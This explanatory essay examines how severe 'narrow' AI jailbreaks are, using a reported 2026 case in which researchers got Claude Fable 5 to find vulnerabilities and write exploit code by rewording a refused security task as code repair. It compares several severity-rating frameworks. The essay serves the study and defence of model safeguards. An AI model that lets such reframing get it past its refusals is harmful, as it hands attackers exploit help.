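A narrow jailbreak works on only one kind of harmful request, or even a single request. It can do serious harm if the attacker needs only that answer and can't get it elsewhere, but very little if weaker models would give the same answer without a jailbreak. In June 2026, a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for almost three weeks. Developers have since proposed severity ratings in which breadth is one factor among several.

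### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access to it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

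Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the researchers reportedly did this by rewording a refused security exercise as ordinary code repair.

On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, the government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

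In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of jailbreaking Fable 5, and said officials had given it only verbal evidence. This account comes from the company the order affected. A likely reason for the alarm is that Fable 5 without its safeguards would be about as capable as Mythos 5. Techzine repeats a claim that the US National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours.

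Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

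### What the Amazon finding showed

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by claiming that the jailbreak was narrow, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It also claimed that the answers gave an attacker nothing new.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports the second claim. It reports that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

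If these tests were fair, they are strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were nearly harmless. A fair test has to give every model the same starting point, because a flaw is much easier to find once someone knows where to look. Anthropic doesn't describe how it prompted the other models or how many tries they needed.

The tests are weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could do. Suppose the bakery customer asks the assistant to correct the spelling in a half-finished recipe for plain scones, and the assistant also fills in the missing quantities. Any cookbook has a scone recipe, so the bakery has lost nothing, but the owner would still want to know whether the same request works for the lemon cake.

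Anthropic says that the Amazon technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. But the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the report, and a test on simple flaws can't show how well a model finds difficult ones. A better test would apply the technique to software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 still found nothing that weaker models miss, Anthropic's claim would be much more convincing.

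The claim that the jailbreak was narrow is also debatable. Fixing code is only one kind of task, but people can ask for it with almost any program, so a technique that works on every program would have a very large number of targets.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale. It reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but this is a company's summary of a government body's opinion. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the details. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its July tests. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards resist broad attacks, but doesn't show how many narrow jailbreaks remain.

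Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that aren't universal, so recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against recalling a model for just any jailbreak, but it doesn't show that every narrow jailbreak is minor. A government could accept it and still act when a narrow jailbreak reveals something dangerous.

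### The cost of blocking it

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If so, retrying would gain the attacker little. But if those answers were useful, and each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one useful answer.

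When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier may do little to keep people from finding those flaws, but it could still stop them from using the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reports. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but even a low error rate can affect many people when a jailbreak resembles everyday work. Suppose a model receives a million requests to fix code, of which 100 come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests.

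As a precaution, Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a jailbreak can get past the classifiers without obtaining anything dangerous. In the bakery example, the developer might block every question about lemons to protect the cake recipe. A customer who tricks the assistant into explaining how to zest a lemon has got past the safeguard without learning the recipe.

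Anthropic calls jailbreaks of this kind minor, and put all those reported for Fable 5 by 30 June in this group. It calls a jailbreak "narrow harmful" if it obtains a specific harmful behaviour, and considers most of these low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do little with them. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

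Assessors score four properties of a jailbreak:

| Property | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is easier to find or already public |

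Assessors add the scores to get a provisional level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but it can still score on the other three properties. But if its capability gain is zero, the assessment ends at CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests are right that weaker models could match the Amazon jailbreak's answers, the jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 regardless of the debate over whether it was narrow. It might have scored above zero for breadth, since it identified several vulnerabilities.

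Brittleness affects a jailbreak's score mainly through ease of weaponization, which is low if the jailbreak needs skilled prompting and many retries and high if it works on the first or second try. Discoverability depends on who knows about the technique, so a jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports privately can score zero on it but gets the maximum score once it is public.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. It illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbroken model would have given attackers a large advantage if it had found Log4Shell before any other tool could. A model that found it today would give them none, because every security scanner already detects it.

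#### The exception for grave results

Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that a jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. Anthropic says this can apply even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

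The exception is needed because adding up scores can understate the harm from a narrow jailbreak. A prompt that works once in 50 tries, on one program, would score low for breadth and ease of weaponization. But if its one success exposed a flaw in software on millions of computers, the attacker could use that flaw many times without needing the prompt again.

Assessors can also raise the level when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or when a jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others. The second condition matters for narrow jailbreaks because an attacker might use one to find a flaw and another to exploit it, and both could look minor if rated separately.

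### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar framework for jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari reports that the Forum is inviting feedback on Version 1.0 until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

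The framework scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely people are to use it. Assessors combine the scores into a rating from low to critical.

A jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for only one specific action or target and nobody can adapt it to others. It scores three if it works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious software, without being redesigned for each. A prompt tied to one target could score above zero if an attacker can easily rewrite it for another. In the bakery example, the baker's scene mentions only lemon cake, but its scope would score above zero because the customer can adapt it to ginger biscuits.

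Capability gain matters most, and sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating. A jailbreak scores zero if it offers nothing beyond existing models or tools, and three if the jailbroken model is about as capable as one without safeguards. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy such attacks, so a jailbreak that provides one adds little unless the attack is better than those for sale.

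A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum expects developers to handle these jailbreaks through their usual policies and security ratings. The baseline will change as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than it does now.

A broad jailbreak can score low on the likelihood measures. It gets zero for ease of discovery if finding it requires a huge amount of computing power, special infrastructure or privileged access. The jailbreaks that UK AISI found on GPT-5.6 Sol might score low here, because AISI's testers could read the monitoring system's reasoning. The jailbreaks' breadth would still count towards severity.

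Tom's Hardware calls the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's earlier draft, but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum's members make the models the framework will be used to judge, so they have an interest in how it separates minor jailbreaks from serious ones.

### A score that rewards breadth

The bounty programme 0DIN rates jailbreaks very differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* uses this formula:

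score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, or retargetability, is the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. Each runs from 0 to 1, so the final score runs from 0 to 10.

In 0DIN's published example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and its answers average 80% for quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

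If the jailbreak can't be adapted to other subjects, 0DIN sets retargetability to zero. If nothing else changes, the score falls to 4.95. Half of this drop comes from the rule, because a jailbreak that worked on one of three subjects would otherwise keep one point for retargetability and score 5.95.

The table adds two invented cases to the published example.

| Jailbreak | Companies affected | Models affected | Retargetability | Answer quality | Score |
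|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published example | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 subjects | 80% | 6.95 |
| Same example, one subject only | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 0 | 80% | 4.95 |
| Perfect answers, one model and subject | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 0 | 100% | 3.65 |
| Poor answers everywhere | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 subjects | 20% | 7.60 |

The jailbreak with poor answers scores more than twice as high as the one with perfect answers, because 70% of the formula depends on some form of breadth. 0DIN limits this problem by requiring answers to reach a quality threshold of 70% or 80% before it accepts them for a bounty.

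The formula has no term for how dangerous a subject is or whether the answer is available elsewhere. 0DIN's standard tests include copyrighted fiction and a nerve agent. A jailbreak that worked only on the fiction would score the same as one that worked only on the nerve agent, if both affected the same models and produced answers of the same quality. The score is therefore useful for comparing how widely jailbreaks work, but a poor guide to how much harm a narrow one could do.

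### When one answer is enough

Suppose the bakery guards 20 recipes. The lemon cake earns so much that losing its recipe would cost £10,000, while losing each of the others would cost £100. A broad jailbreak that gets every recipe except the lemon cake would cost the bakery £1,900, while a narrow one that gets only the lemon cake recipe would cost it £10,000.

The example assumes that each recipe is valuable on its own and unavailable elsewhere. If the lemon cake recipe is already in a library book, the narrow jailbreak doesn't harm the bakery. If a rival needs all 20 recipes to open a shop, one may be almost worthless to him.

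The case for ranking narrow jailbreaks low by default is strongest for attacks that take many separate steps, as a serious cyberattack can, because a jailbreak that helps with only one step leaves the attacker to complete the rest. Developers also receive more reports than they can treat as emergencies, and Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks for every serious one. If developers treated every report as an emergency, they might fix a universal jailbreak later than they should.

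The opposing argument is that an attacker may already have everything except one answer. This is especially worrying for biological and chemical weapons, where a single missing detail could prevent someone from succeeding. The jailbreak would then need to work only once, even if it failed on every other subject.

Jailbreaks can make answers less accurate, so the attacker must be able to recognise a correct one or have the means to test it. Someone with enough expertise to do either may be less likely to need the model's help, but could still use it to save time or solve one difficult problem.

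Counting prompts can also understate how much help an attacker gets from a narrow jailbreak, because a single message can start a long task. A request to fix a program, for example, may lead the model to read thousands of lines of code and test many possible changes. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone.

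Quickly blocking a brittle jailbreak does much more to prevent further misuse than to limit the harm from one valuable answer an attacker has already obtained, because some of that harm can't be undone.

Developers can reasonably use breadth to decide which reports to investigate first, provided that someone also checks the worst answer each jailbreak can produce. Anthropic's exception allows for this, but only if the assessors recognise the danger. They have a lot of discretion over the initial capability score. A zero ends the assessment, and whether a jailbreak gets one depends on which other tools the assessors use for comparison.

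Developers usually make these judgements about their own models. Gleave and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he knows the process first-hand but also has a stake in how companies treat outside testers. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

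Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and has promised to share significant findings and new safeguards with the government for independent testing. An outside assessor could have checked Anthropic's central claim about the Amazon jailbreak by giving Fable 5 and weaker models the same unfamiliar code, including some flaws that only Mythos 5 had been able to find.
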